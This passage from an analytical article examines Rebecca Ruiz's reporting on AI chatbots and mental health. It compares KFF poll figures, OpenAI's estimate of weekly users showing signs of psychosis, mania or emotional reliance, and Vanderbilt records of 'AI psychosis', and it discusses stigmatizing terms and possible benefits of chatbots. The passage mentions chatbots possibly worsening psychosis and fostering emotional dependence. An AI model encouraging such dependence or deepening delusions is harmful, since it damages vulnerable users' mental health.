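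Better figures are now available. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, found that 32 percent of adults had used AI for health information in the past year, and 16 percent for mental health information. The poll surveyed 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. In June, another KFF (2026) poll found that 29 percent used AI for health information monthly, up from 17 percent two years earlier. These figures support Ruiz on the size of the subject, but they do not fully answer her question, because the 16 percent includes both people who once asked about an antidepressant's side effects and people who confide in ChatGPT every night.

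Ruiz also said that mental health experts worry about scale, because even if the problem affected 1 percent of users, that would be a lot of people. She used 1 percent as an illustration, and the measured rates are far lower.

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Ruiz's illustration, share of chatbot users | 1% |
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week (OpenAI) | 0.07% |
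| Mental health patients with recorded AI psychosis (Bergson and colleagues) | 0.013% |

These rates are not interchangeable. OpenAI's figure, which Raicu quotes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, so it is not a rate of harm. It also covers only one week, and the share over a year could be higher. The Vanderbilt figure is probably too low, because it counts only cases that a clinician noticed and wrote down, and the records go back to the month after ChatGPT came out. Still, 1 percent looks too high for psychosis. The argument about scale still holds, because 0.07 percent of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated. DIGIT also reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of emotional attachment or reliance,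 which would be about 1.2 million people.

### Stigma and sensationalism

Ruiz hopes that journalists who cover technology and mental health will avoid stigmatizing or sensationalizing the problems they describe. She acknowledged that "AI psychosis" can be a very sensational term, and experts quoted in TechRadar's *Do you have 'AI psychosis'?* also question it. She kept the term and explained it, which is defensible because readers were already seeing it elsewhere. But more people see a headline than read the explanation under it, and the term suggests that AI causes psychosis, which her article denies.

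The announcement for the September 2025 panel on responsible reporting about chatbots used the phrase "commit suicide". The guidelines that Ruiz helps to promote, and that she recommended to Blum's readers, advise against that phrase.

### Possible benefits and the CES session

A public health view also has to consider the benefits, though the evidence for them is weaker than the number of users might suggest. Science Friday reported that people had downloaded companion chatbots roughly half a billion times and that such relationships "might ease loneliness", which is a possibility rather than a trial result. Access is a stronger argument for chatbots. Most people in KFF's March poll who used AI for health information wanted quick advice, and about one in five cited the cost or difficulty of getting care as a major reason. Without a chatbot, those people may get no help at all. Seventeen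 of the Vanderbilt patients, all with a psychotic disorder, had used AI for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes, with no recorded harm.

Ruiz opposes using ChatGPT as a therapist, but she does not reject AI in mental health care, which her CES profile, *Rebecca Ruiz*, lists among her interests. Her 40-minute CES session on January 7, 2026, "Youth Mental Health: Helping a Generation Thrive in a Digital World", started from the premise that behavioral science can shape digital platforms to help large numbers of young people, a more hopeful view than in most of her reporting. The session is the latest firmly dated evidence of her post at Mashable. Independent pages list no AI stories by her from later in 2026, but they would miss most of what she writes for Mashable.
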